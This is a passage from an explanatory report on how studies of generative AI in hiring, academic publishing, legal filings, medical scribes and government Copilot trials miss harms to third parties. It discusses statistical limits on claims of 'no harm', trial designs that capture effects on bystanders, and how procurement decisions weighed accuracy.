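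To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Freelancers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. Employers gained very slightly, because paying about 5% less just outweighed hiring weaker freelancers.

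The 19% and 14% are simulated, so they don't show that able freelancers have lost that much work. In the simulation, employers also see only the price and a few facts about each applicant, such as reputation and country. Real employers can look for other evidence. In Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job to see how it goes.

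*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined how employers on the same site responded to the AI tool. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with other members. Access seemed to raise an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 5.2%, though this result is fragile. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and hearing back weakened by 52%.

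The link weakened by 36% even for letters written without the site's tool. Some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT, but applicants who still tailored theirs by hand got less for the effort because other people were using AI, which is a third-party harm. Employers instead paid more attention to applicants' reputations on the site, which newcomers don't have yet.

Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or pay in the five months after the launch. The simulation's 5% fall in pay hadn't appeared, but the tool was writing only about 17% of letters, whereas the simulation assumes that every letter is uninformative.

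### An individual gain and a shared loss

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a trial with almost half a million people who had just joined an online labour market. A random half got software that suggested corrections to their profiles, which serve as CVs on the site, and they were 8% more likely to find work than the other half. According to the paper's 2023 draft, employers later rated the workers in both groups at about 8.84 out of 10, so there was no sign that better writing had led employers to hire worse workers.

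Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers recognise ability. This can be consistent with the results from Freelancer.com, partly because the tools were different. Their 2021 trial used software that corrected spelling, grammar and style in what people had already written. Freelancer.com's tool could write a whole response to a job description, including the details that used to show an applicant had read the description.

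A writing tool can give one person a real advantage that disappears once everyone has the tool. Suppose ten people apply for one job and each has a 10% chance. A polished letter makes an applicant twice as likely to get the job as any one rival. If only one applicant has the tool, their chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, and everyone else's falls to 9%. A trial would correctly report a large benefit. If all ten have the tool, each is back to a 10% chance. If the best applicant used to be the one with the polished letter, the employer has also lost a way to find that person.

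Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 trial could not show how much of the 8% came from displacing other applicants. They expected this effect to be small, because the newcomers were competing with established workers on the site. Better writing also doesn't always help the applicant. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) describes an experiment by economists at Tilburg University in which recruiters from large Dutch companies judged letters written with and without ChatGPT. AI improved the letters but not the applicants' chances, because it mainly polished the generic parts and the recruiters cared more about personal motivation.

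### A trial that counted the other side's time

Employers also write with AI, and in this case a trial measured the effects on people outside the firm. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), randomly chosen employers on an online labour market could ask AI for a first draft of a job post. Employers with this option were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more hires than the control group.

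Job seekers were worse off when employers used AI to write job posts. Wiles and Horton (2024) report in *More, but Worse*, an earlier draft covering 181,962 employers, that the group with AI received 106,565 more applications. Hiring did not rise, so the extra applications led to no additional jobs overall. In the later version, they estimate that job seekers lost six times the value of the time employers saved on each post. AI saved employers about three and a half of the roughly 8 minutes it took to write a post, while job seekers lost the equivalent of about 21 minutes.

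Easier writing did damage in two ways. There were more posts to read, and a detailed post no longer showed that an employer was serious. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that before AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote more and attracted more applicants. With AI, all posts were about the same length, and those that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. Wiles suggests charging employers a small fee, perhaps ten cents or a dollar, to discourage posts from people who don't intend to hire.

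About three-quarters of the employers offered an AI draft chose to use it. The trial could detect the harm to job seekers because the website had records on them as well as on employers.

### More manuscripts for the same reviewers

Scientific journals depend on volunteers to check papers before publication. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI was increasing the number of papers, using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers shared online before a journal has accepted them. An algorithm estimated from each abstract whether the researchers had used AI. Those who began using it posted more papers than similar researchers did: 36% more on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science).

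The increases may overstate AI's effect. A researcher counts as an AI user from the first paper that the algorithm flags, so people enter the group just as they finish a paper, which may be a productive time for them anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. The algorithm also misses people who heavily edit AI's text.

The paper's second result is that complex prose was no longer a sign of good research when AI had helped write it. Among papers with no detected AI use, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. So reviewers could still recognise weak research behind impressive prose, but they had to read the paper to do so.

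Submissions have kept growing. The publisher Springer Nature received 3.1 million in 2025, over 30% more than the year before, according to figures cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, according to a study by Gartenberg and colleagues described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Much of the increase came from manuscripts that appeared to contain a lot of AI text. The review cautions that the study covered only one journal and relied on commercial detection software.

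When a journal gets more submissions, its editors' work can grow more than its reviewers' work. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that editors at *Organization Science* were much more likely to reject AI-heavy manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Suppose a journal used to get 100 papers and send 50 to reviewers. If it now gets 142 and sends 10 of the extra 42 to reviewers, its editors have 42% more papers to look at, while its reviewers have 20% more.

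Journals can still run out of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a journal's letter rejecting a paper unread because its reviewers could not keep up with a dramatic rise in submissions. The rejected authors had done nothing to cause the rise, so they too are third parties. However, the letter doesn't mention AI. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of editors linked AI to the growing volume of submissions, but their observations did not establish that it was the cause. One had seen more incoherent papers but could not tell whether AI was responsible.

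It is also hard to tell how much reviewing capacity is left. Reviewers at some journals accept a smaller share of invitations than they used to, but Achim points out that total capacity also depends on how many reviewers there are. In Achim's mathematical model, the amount of properly checked knowledge can fall once papers become easy enough to produce, even if editors make the best possible decisions. Finding out whether any field has reached that point would require data on reviewers' hours.

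Journals and websites are already limiting submissions. arXiv now allows each person two a month, as Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. A machine-learning journal whose submissions had tripled in a year introduced quotas in July 2026, and *California Management Review* began charging a fee in September. A quota can improve quality without anyone detecting AI, because authors usually know which of their papers is best and will submit that one. But a limit of two a month also holds back someone who has three good papers ready.

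### Citations to cases that don't exist

Lawyers and people representing themselves sometimes submit AI-written arguments that cite invented court decisions. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025, and Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

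The count has risen more than tenfold in 15 months, but more people are using AI and judges have learned to look for invented citations, so the rise doesn't mean that AI-assisted filings have become ten times less reliable. The database doesn't count filings that used AI without a problem. It also misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and Charlotin told NPR that there were probably many more cases.

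Each fake citation creates work for people who didn't write it. The opposing lawyer has to search for the case and then confirm that it doesn't exist. In a January 2026 ruling, Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned that such errors wasted the time and money of the opposing party and the court (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). She added that they could harm the reputations of judges falsely credited with invented opinions.

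Kevins's ruling shows who bears the cost, but AFP gives no amount. Another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over AI errors, but the fine was a punishment, not an estimate of what the other side spent. Volunteers who check false reports of software flaws face a similar burden, though in a lawsuit the court can make the sender pay. The errors don't necessarily change who wins. The judge who imposed the fine still granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right about the law.

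### People writing in a second language

Good English used to give people an advantage over others whose research or skills were just as good. In the preprint study, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most from AI, with increases of 43% to 89% depending on the website, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern fits the idea that AI removes a language barrier. Readers also benefit if they get useful research that would otherwise not have been written.

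AI can make some people's ability easier to recognise. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to AI increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9% overall, because the pitches became more alike. But it made judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. AI helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts, presumably because the experts had more to say once language was less of a barrier.

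These gains may not last if readers stop trusting good writing. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors could rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. A talented newcomer with imperfect English could then write a better letter with AI, but readers might no longer take it seriously.

### Which effects are measured

The studies give very different kinds of evidence. In the table, "inferred" means that people have concluded there is a harm or benefit mainly because a count is rising, without measuring the harm or benefit itself.

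| Effect | Who it affects | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored letters count for less | Applicants who write their own | Measured: employers' responses |
| Able freelancers get less work | Able freelancers | Simulated |
| More applications without more hires | Job seekers | Measured in a randomised trial; the value of the lost time is an estimate |
| Less reviewing time per paper | Reviewers and other authors | Inferred from submissions |
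| Time spent checking invented citations | Opposing parties and courts | Inferred from case counts, with judges' statements |
| More papers by second-language writers | Those writers | Measured, but AI may not be the only cause |
| Useful research that would have gone unwritten | Readers | Inferred from the number of papers |
| Expertise is easier to recognise | Experts from non-English-speaking countries | Measured in experiments |

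## Why are the same outcomes left out, and how could a trial include them?

Because one website kept records on both employers and applicants, the trial of AI-written job posts could count what job seekers lost. But most researchers get their data from the software the user works in, which mainly logs what the user does.

The outcomes recorded in the audit grids closely match what the logs captured. The customer-service studies had chat logs and reported outcomes for the customer. At Microsoft, researchers could report colleagues' approvals and comments because these leave a record, but the time a reviewer spends reading is much harder to log.

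People outside the firm are even harder to include, because another organisation holds their records. In the dispute over scribes and billing, UCSF knew which doctors had a scribe but saw only its own revenue. The Blue Cross insurers had claims from many hospitals but mostly had to guess which of them used AI. A hospital also has little reason to pay for a study of costs that fall on an insurer.

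Some harms appear after a trial ends, or are too rare for it to detect. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from drug research. The drug heparin can cause a dangerous clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, but one trial looked for it only during the first five days after surgery.

Vendors' influence can't explain most of the missing outcomes, although a vendor has little reason to look for harms that would put off buyers. Vendors often supply the tool, and sometimes the data or the researchers too. GitHub ran its own trial of the quality of Copilot users' code, and its owner, Microsoft, provided the data on Copilot in email and documents. But METR doesn't sell coding assistants, and its trials also left out reviewers' hours. UCLA was choosing a scribe for its doctors, not selling one. In medical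 research more widely, Junqueira and colleagues describe poor reporting of harms as common whether or not a drug company sponsors the trial.

### Scribes and the rules for medical devices

Regulators can require safety evidence that a vendor would not otherwise collect, but many scribes fall outside medical device rules. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that this helped scribes spread and left vendors with little commercial reason to publish safety data.

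Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, set out its position on AI scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026). It does not class a scribe as a medical device if the scribe only transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review. The classification depends on what the manufacturer claims the product is for. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe with the same functions counts as a device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.

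Vendors therefore have an incentive to measure and advertise only the doctor's time. A vendor that tested its scribe's effect on patients and advertised a good result could bring the product under device regulation, which it would otherwise avoid.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a scribe does more than record, because it selects what is important enough to include in the summary. The college adds that the health service previously required suppliers on its approved list to register their scribes as Class I devices. That rule may not have produced much evidence either, since British law requires outside certification only for devices above Class I.

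The American position is less settled. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated some documentation software as administrative support, but its view of the full range of these tools remains unclear (Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026)). In Australia, a scribe counts as a device if it produces a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner did not state (GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*). After a year of talks with vendors, the Australian regulator announced action against those whose scribes worked as devices without approval (The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026)).

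Classifying scribes as medical devices would not guarantee better evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices and found that manufacturers reported no safety assessment results for 496 of them. A regulator would have to ask specifically for the missing evidence, such as the number of errors that remain in signed notes.

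### How much does "no harm" rule out?

A trial that records no harm may still have tested a harmful tool. If the probability of harm in each case is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of the plausible range:

p ≈ 3/n

If researchers find no injuries in 8,000 visits, they can rule out injury rates above about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence. That limit is 3 divided by the number of visits, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

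Most medical trials of AI are far smaller. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 randomised trials with a median of 100 participants. If half the participants in a trial of that size used the AI and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%.

The formula also assumes that researchers detect every injury. If they detect only a share d, the limit rises to 3/(dn). In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm to patients. Hospitals missed 49% of cases from October 2018, according to TechTarget, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. Staff often hadn't considered the missed events to be harm, or said they didn't normally record events of that kind.

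| Share of injuries detected | Highest plausible rate after no reports in 8,000 visits |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 2,700 |
| 51%, as in the newer hospital data | 1 in 1,400 |
| 14%, as in the 2012 report | 1 in 370 |
| 10% | 1 in 270 |

The same problem affects the UCLA trial, in which doctors reported a single mild event. If they reported only one event in ten, the highest plausible rate would rise from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 270. One in ten is a guess, but not an extreme one. An injury caused by a symptom missing from a note may be harder to recognise than an injury on a hospital ward, because the patient may never connect it with the note.

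Even after ruling out a high rate of harm, researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the tool adds any. Suppose ordinary notes lead to harm for one patient in 20,000 and a scribe doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need about 470,000 visits in each group, even if researchers found every injury.

Mistakes in signed notes are much easier to count than injuries. If 3% of ordinary notes and 5% of notes written with a scribe contained a serious error, about 1,500 notes per group would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The error count is a proxy for injuries, but a much closer one than minutes saved.

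Researchers can also combine trials. If they found no injuries in ten trials of 15,000 visits each, the combined results would rule out injury rates above 1 in 50,000. But this works only if researchers looked for injuries in a similar way in all ten trials and reported that they found none.

### Reporting rules in medicine and economics

Medicine has rules meant to make such statements routine. CONSORT Harms, an extension of the main CONSORT guideline, asks researchers to define the harms they will look for, explain how they looked, and report zero if they found none. If a paper leaves out an outcome, the researchers should say why and where to find the data. Junqueira and colleagues advise against calling a treatment "safe", and warn that poor monitoring is not evidence that no harm occurred. (They wrote the extension for the 2010 version of the main checklist, which Hopewell, Chan and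 colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, have since updated.)

CONSORT-AI, an extension for AI trials, covers mistakes made by the AI system. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, researchers should describe any analysis of performance errors, or explain why they did none. A scribe trial could follow that rule without measuring errors, as long as its report explained why.

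Researchers often don't follow these rules. Ko and colleagues found that 27 of 74 trial reports (36.5%) fully met the requirement on errors. Only nine cited CONSORT-AI, and those nine did not do detectably better on that requirement than the rest. No report fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input, which for a scribe could mean a recording in which the patient is barely audible.

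*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher figure for the same requirement, 77% in 65 trials. The difference doesn't show that reporting got worse, because Martindale and colleagues counted a trial as compliant if the requirement did not apply to it, while Ko and colleagues gave credit only when a report met every part. The earlier trials also mostly tested other kinds of AI, such as software that spots growths during a colonoscopy.

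These outcomes are left out partly because of how trials are planned. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that both protocols and published results consistently lacked information on how researchers would identify errors. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of tools that advise on diagnosis or treatment, only two of 11 studies had planned any structured monitoring of adverse events.

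A checklist alone seems to change little. Junqueira and colleagues examined earlier reviews covering 522 trials of all kinds and found that compliance with the items in the 2004 version of CONSORT Harms ranged from 9% to 69%. Reporting had improved only slightly since that version was published. Journals could require the use of a checklist, but of the 52 journals in the review by Martindale and colleagues, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

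Economists running field experiments have no widely used equivalent of CONSORT Harms. They often register their main outcomes in advance, but a paper on a coding assistant can omit software outages without saying whether anyone looked for them. Mondal and Bhardwaj call for shared reporting standards for generative AI, modelled on CONSORT.

The medical rules mostly suit trials in which the participants are the people at risk, so copying them would not be enough. In a scribe trial, the participants are usually doctors, but an error may harm a patient who never enrolled. Economists have more practice measuring effects on bystanders, as in the job-post trial, so a good standard would borrow from both medicine and economics.

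### When the control group does the extra work

Extra reviewing by the control group may have made Copilot look better in the company trials than it is. A made-up example shows how large this bias can be. Ten programmers each work 40 hours a week and share the reviewing equally. A code change takes three hours to write and one hour to review, so each programmer writes ten changes a week and reviews ten. A trial then gives five of the programmers, chosen at random, an AI assistant that cuts the time to write a change to two hours.

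| Situation | Hours spent reviewing | Changes written per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has AI | 10 | 10 |
| Trial: programmers with AI | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| Trial: programmers without AI | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Everyone has AI | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The trial compares an output of 14.1 with the assistant to 9.4 without it and finds a gain of 50%. If the company gives everyone the assistant, output rises from 10 to 13.3, a gain of only 33%. The trial exaggerates the benefit because programmers without AI lose almost two hours a week to extra reviewing, and programmers with AI review less than they would if all their colleagues were producing more code.

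The AI code in this example is no worse than other code. If it took longer to review, the bias would be larger. Interference can also make the tool look less useful than it is, because the control group speeds up if people with AI write clearer code or teach their colleagues what they learn from the assistant.

### Designs that fill particular gaps

Assigning AI to whole teams removes this bias if each team reviews its own code. In the example, teams with AI would write 13.3 changes per person and teams without it 10, so the trial would measure the correct gain of 33%. Microsoft assigned Copilot by team to some of its developers.

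Trials that assign whole teams need more people because teammates tend to have similar results, so each extra teammate adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ measures how similar teammates' results are, from 0 to 1. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a trial that would need 500 people if it assigned them individually would need 950. Assigning whole teams also doesn't help if the extra work falls on someone outside the team, such as a specialist who receives a clinic's referrals.

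A trial could also vary the share of people who get the tool. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested a programme that helped young, educated job seekers in France find work. They randomly set the share who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then chose the individuals at random. They could then compare job seekers without help in markets where many of their rivals had it with job seekers in markets where nobody had it.

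After eight months, people who got help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly from taking jobs that people without help would otherwise have got, so the programme had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in a single city would have shown the early gain but not the harm to people without help.

A hospital group could do the same with scribes, giving them to none, half or all of the doctors at each clinic and timing how long doctors without scribes spend on their colleagues' notes. The main difficulty is that the design needs many sites, and few organisations have close to 235. It also can't detect an effect that reaches every site equally, such as an insurer cutting payments nationwide.

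Researchers can measure the effort of correcting work directly by giving finished work to people who don't know how it was produced. The two-phase experiment on maintaining code did this. For scribes, a doctor who wasn't at the visit could read the signed note and decide what to do next. Researchers would record the time taken and compare the decision with one based on the full recording. Reading the 3,000 notes in the error-counting trial above at ten minutes each would take doctors 500 hours, which is expensive. Some doctors may also recognise an AI-written note from its style. Readers in an experiment also usually can't phone the author with a question, as a real colleague could.

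Researchers can plant known errors to test how well doctors check the software's work. If doctors correct only half of the planted errors, a trial that relies on them to report errors has probably missed many real ones too. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. But in a real clinic, someone must remove every planted error before anybody acts on it. Doctors who know about the test will probably check more carefully than usual, and testing them without their knowledge raises questions of consent. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones the software actually makes.

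To detect harms that appear later, researchers can link the trial's records to insurance claims, hospital admissions or complaints. They can then track a note's effects after the doctor signs it, including on patients who later go to another hospital. Linking records requires legal permission, cooperation from other organisations and often a wait of a year or more. Detecting rare injuries still requires a very large number of patients.

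Because a scribe can increase the number of diagnoses billed, its patients may look sicker in claims data when their health hasn't changed. Deaths and emergency admissions depend less on how a doctor writes the note. Complaints undercount harm because many injured people never complain. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning. Actual harm occurred in 16% of the reports, but such reports can't give a reliable rate because many cases go unreported.

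### Why a first trial should stay narrow

Few research teams could afford all of these designs at once, and most would be a poor use of money in a first trial. One of the two scribes at UCLA made no detectable difference to the time doctors spent on notes. A hospital could reject it on that result without spending another year looking for rare injuries.

Measuring more outcomes also produces more false alarms. If a tool has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, and researchers test each at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a single primary outcome and treating the rest as leads for a later study.

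Another problem with long trials is that the software changes. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. By the time researchers have followed patients for two years, hospitals may be using a different model that makes fewer errors or new ones.

The case for measuring only a narrow set of outcomes weakens once a tool is widely used. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro write that clinics have adopted AI scribes at a pace rarely seen for digital technology in health care. They suggest mandatory incident reports and repeated evaluation as the underlying models change. Both could continue after a trial ends.

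Even a small first trial can make that later work much cheaper. Researchers can record who had the tool, when they had it and which version they used, and get permission at the start to link those records to others. Ko and colleagues found that only 23% of reports gave full information about the version. With these records and the permission to link them, another team could return two years later and check for delayed injuries, or for mistakes that less exhausted doctors had avoided.

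## Do the missing outcomes change decisions to adopt?

Missing evidence matters to a buyer only if it would have changed the decision. Public bodies are a good place to check this, because auditors and evaluators publish how those bodies bought their tools. In Ontario, Canada, the purchasing agency approved AI scribes knowing that they made mistakes.

### How Ontario chose its scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to doctors and other health professionals from April 2025. Shelley Spence, the province's independent auditor general, examined the process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Vendors first had to declare that their software met basic requirements. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

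| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
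| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to pass, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have passed with 407 points if it got full marks for everything else. The 4% slightly understates the attention to accuracy, because the clinical format score also covered whether the vendor monitored and improved its notes.

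To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine of the 20 scribes invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six of those missed them in both.

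Two recordings are far too few to measure how often a scribe makes mistakes. A scribe that makes a serious error in a tenth of its notes would still have an 81% chance of producing two notes without one. The evaluators also did not see the vendors generate the notes. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The test was harsh in one respect, because no doctor had corrected the drafts. It also had no notes written by doctors for comparison.

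Spence reported no harm to patients, but her office examined the purchase and not what happened to patients afterwards. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors came from testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He also said scribes save doctors about five hours a week. But the software was not required to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note. When Spence noticed her own doctor using a scribe, she asked the practice to make sure it was checking the notes.

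Other possible harms got even less scrutiny. Eleven approved vendors submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessments of privacy and security threats. Vendors had to describe how they controlled bias, such as bias against patients with certain accents, but did not have to supply test results. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that this reliance on vendors' own claims was a more important finding than the hallucinations.

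### Would a heavier weight have changed the result?

Spence recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases, and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the heavier weights, replying that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight.

The published averages suggest that Supply Ontario accepted the more powerful change. The approved vendors averaged 60% for accuracy and 77% for everything else. If accuracy counts for a share w of the total and the other criteria shrink in proportion, a vendor with those average scores gets:

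total = 60w + 77(1 − w)

Raising accuracy's weight, w, from 4% to 20% gives this vendor a score of 73.6%, which still passes. The vendor would fail only if accuracy counted for more than 41% of the score. But a separate 70% minimum for accuracy would have excluded it. Some vendors presumably did better than average and others worse, so this calculation doesn't show how many of the 20 would have failed.

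Supply Ontario's promise may not have that effect, though. In its reply, the agency says that the minimum scores will emphasise security and privacy, but it doesn't mention accuracy.

Ontario is poor evidence that buyers choose badly because published trials leave out errors. The evaluators had seen errors from all 20 approved scribes, but the scoring rules gave those errors little weight. Another trial that measured more outcomes might have made no difference. Better evidence about harm to patients could have persuaded officials to write different rules, but the audit doesn't show whether it would have.

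### What British departments measured

In late 2024, 12 British public bodies with 20,000 licences between them tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings, for three months. The Government Digital Service, the government's central digital unit, reported the results in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them each day, in bands from under five minutes to more than an hour. The average was 26 minutes, with each answer counted as the middle of its band and the top band counted as 60 minutes.

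The survey also covered usage, effectiveness at particular tasks, satisfaction and how people would feel about losing Copilot. It had no comparison group, and the researchers could not identify how people spent the time they saved. They did not separately survey colleagues who received the emails and documents produced with Copilot.

The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, users kept diaries recording, for each task, how long it took, how long they estimated it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task anyway. If they didn't use the result or would not have done the task without Copilot, the evaluators counted all the time spent on it as a loss.

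This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The method removes savings on work that nobody needed, which the larger survey could not do. But it can be too strict, because a summary that would not exist without Copilot counts as a loss even if it helps several colleagues.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain either result.

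Unusually, the evaluators asked six colleagues without licences whether they had noticed any effects, and none had seen productivity improve. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, but said that this was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. A larger trial could easily have found a productivity gain, or a harm to colleagues, that these six people had missed.

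Two other departments used larger comparison groups. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users and adjusted for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI. HMRC, the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random. After correcting for uneven use and for who answered the survey, it estimated that Copilot saved about an hour a week, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

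| Trial | Comparison | Estimated saving | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-government | None | 26 minutes a day | Departments decided separately |
| Work and Pensions | Non-users, without random allocation | 19 minutes a day | Free version for all staff from April 2025 |
| HMRC | Random allocation of licences | About 12 minutes a day | 32,000 paid licences, starting in October 2025 |
| Business and Trade | Small groups of non-users | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost, depending on the task | Pilot licences ended; value for money still under study in September 2025 |

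The daily estimates fall as the comparisons get stricter. Enthusiastic volunteers may have inflated the simpler survey's estimate, but the departments also do different work and asked different questions. All the daily estimates rely on users' reports, so even the most careful one leaves out the time other people spent correcting users' drafts.

HMRC and the Department for Business and Trade both took part in the cross-government trial, but they made different decisions. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HMRC linked its purchase to its own pilot, which had projected savings of two million hours a year. That is 40 hours a year for each of the 50,000 licences HMRC planned to have in 2026, or a little under an hour a week. HMRC therefore seems to have been willing to buy Copilot for a much smaller saving than 26 minutes a day.

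The Department for Business and Trade took back its licences months before it published the evaluation, because the pilot had ended and not because of the results. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the findings would inform internal recommendations.

### Do trial results drive the purchases?

Officials expect buyers to use trial results. The Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) describes a trial in which users of coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day. It says the evidence will be the "backbone" of future business cases, and cites the experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. The main outcomes it lists are usage, productivity, time saved and satisfaction. A business case built on users' own estimates of time saved could be badly wrong, because the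 programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about their own speed.

In June 2026 NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 health service staff. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026) reports that an earlier trial with more than 30,000 workers found an average saving of 43 minutes a day.

The clearest link between a finding and a decision comes from the environment department, Defra, where trials showed that Copilot particularly helped staff who were neurodivergent or had disabilities. Defra's *Copilot and me* (2026) explains that the department then offered full licences as a reasonable adjustment, a change that an employer makes so that a disabled person can do their job. If the trials had recorded only the average time saved, Defra would have had less reason to target licences this way.

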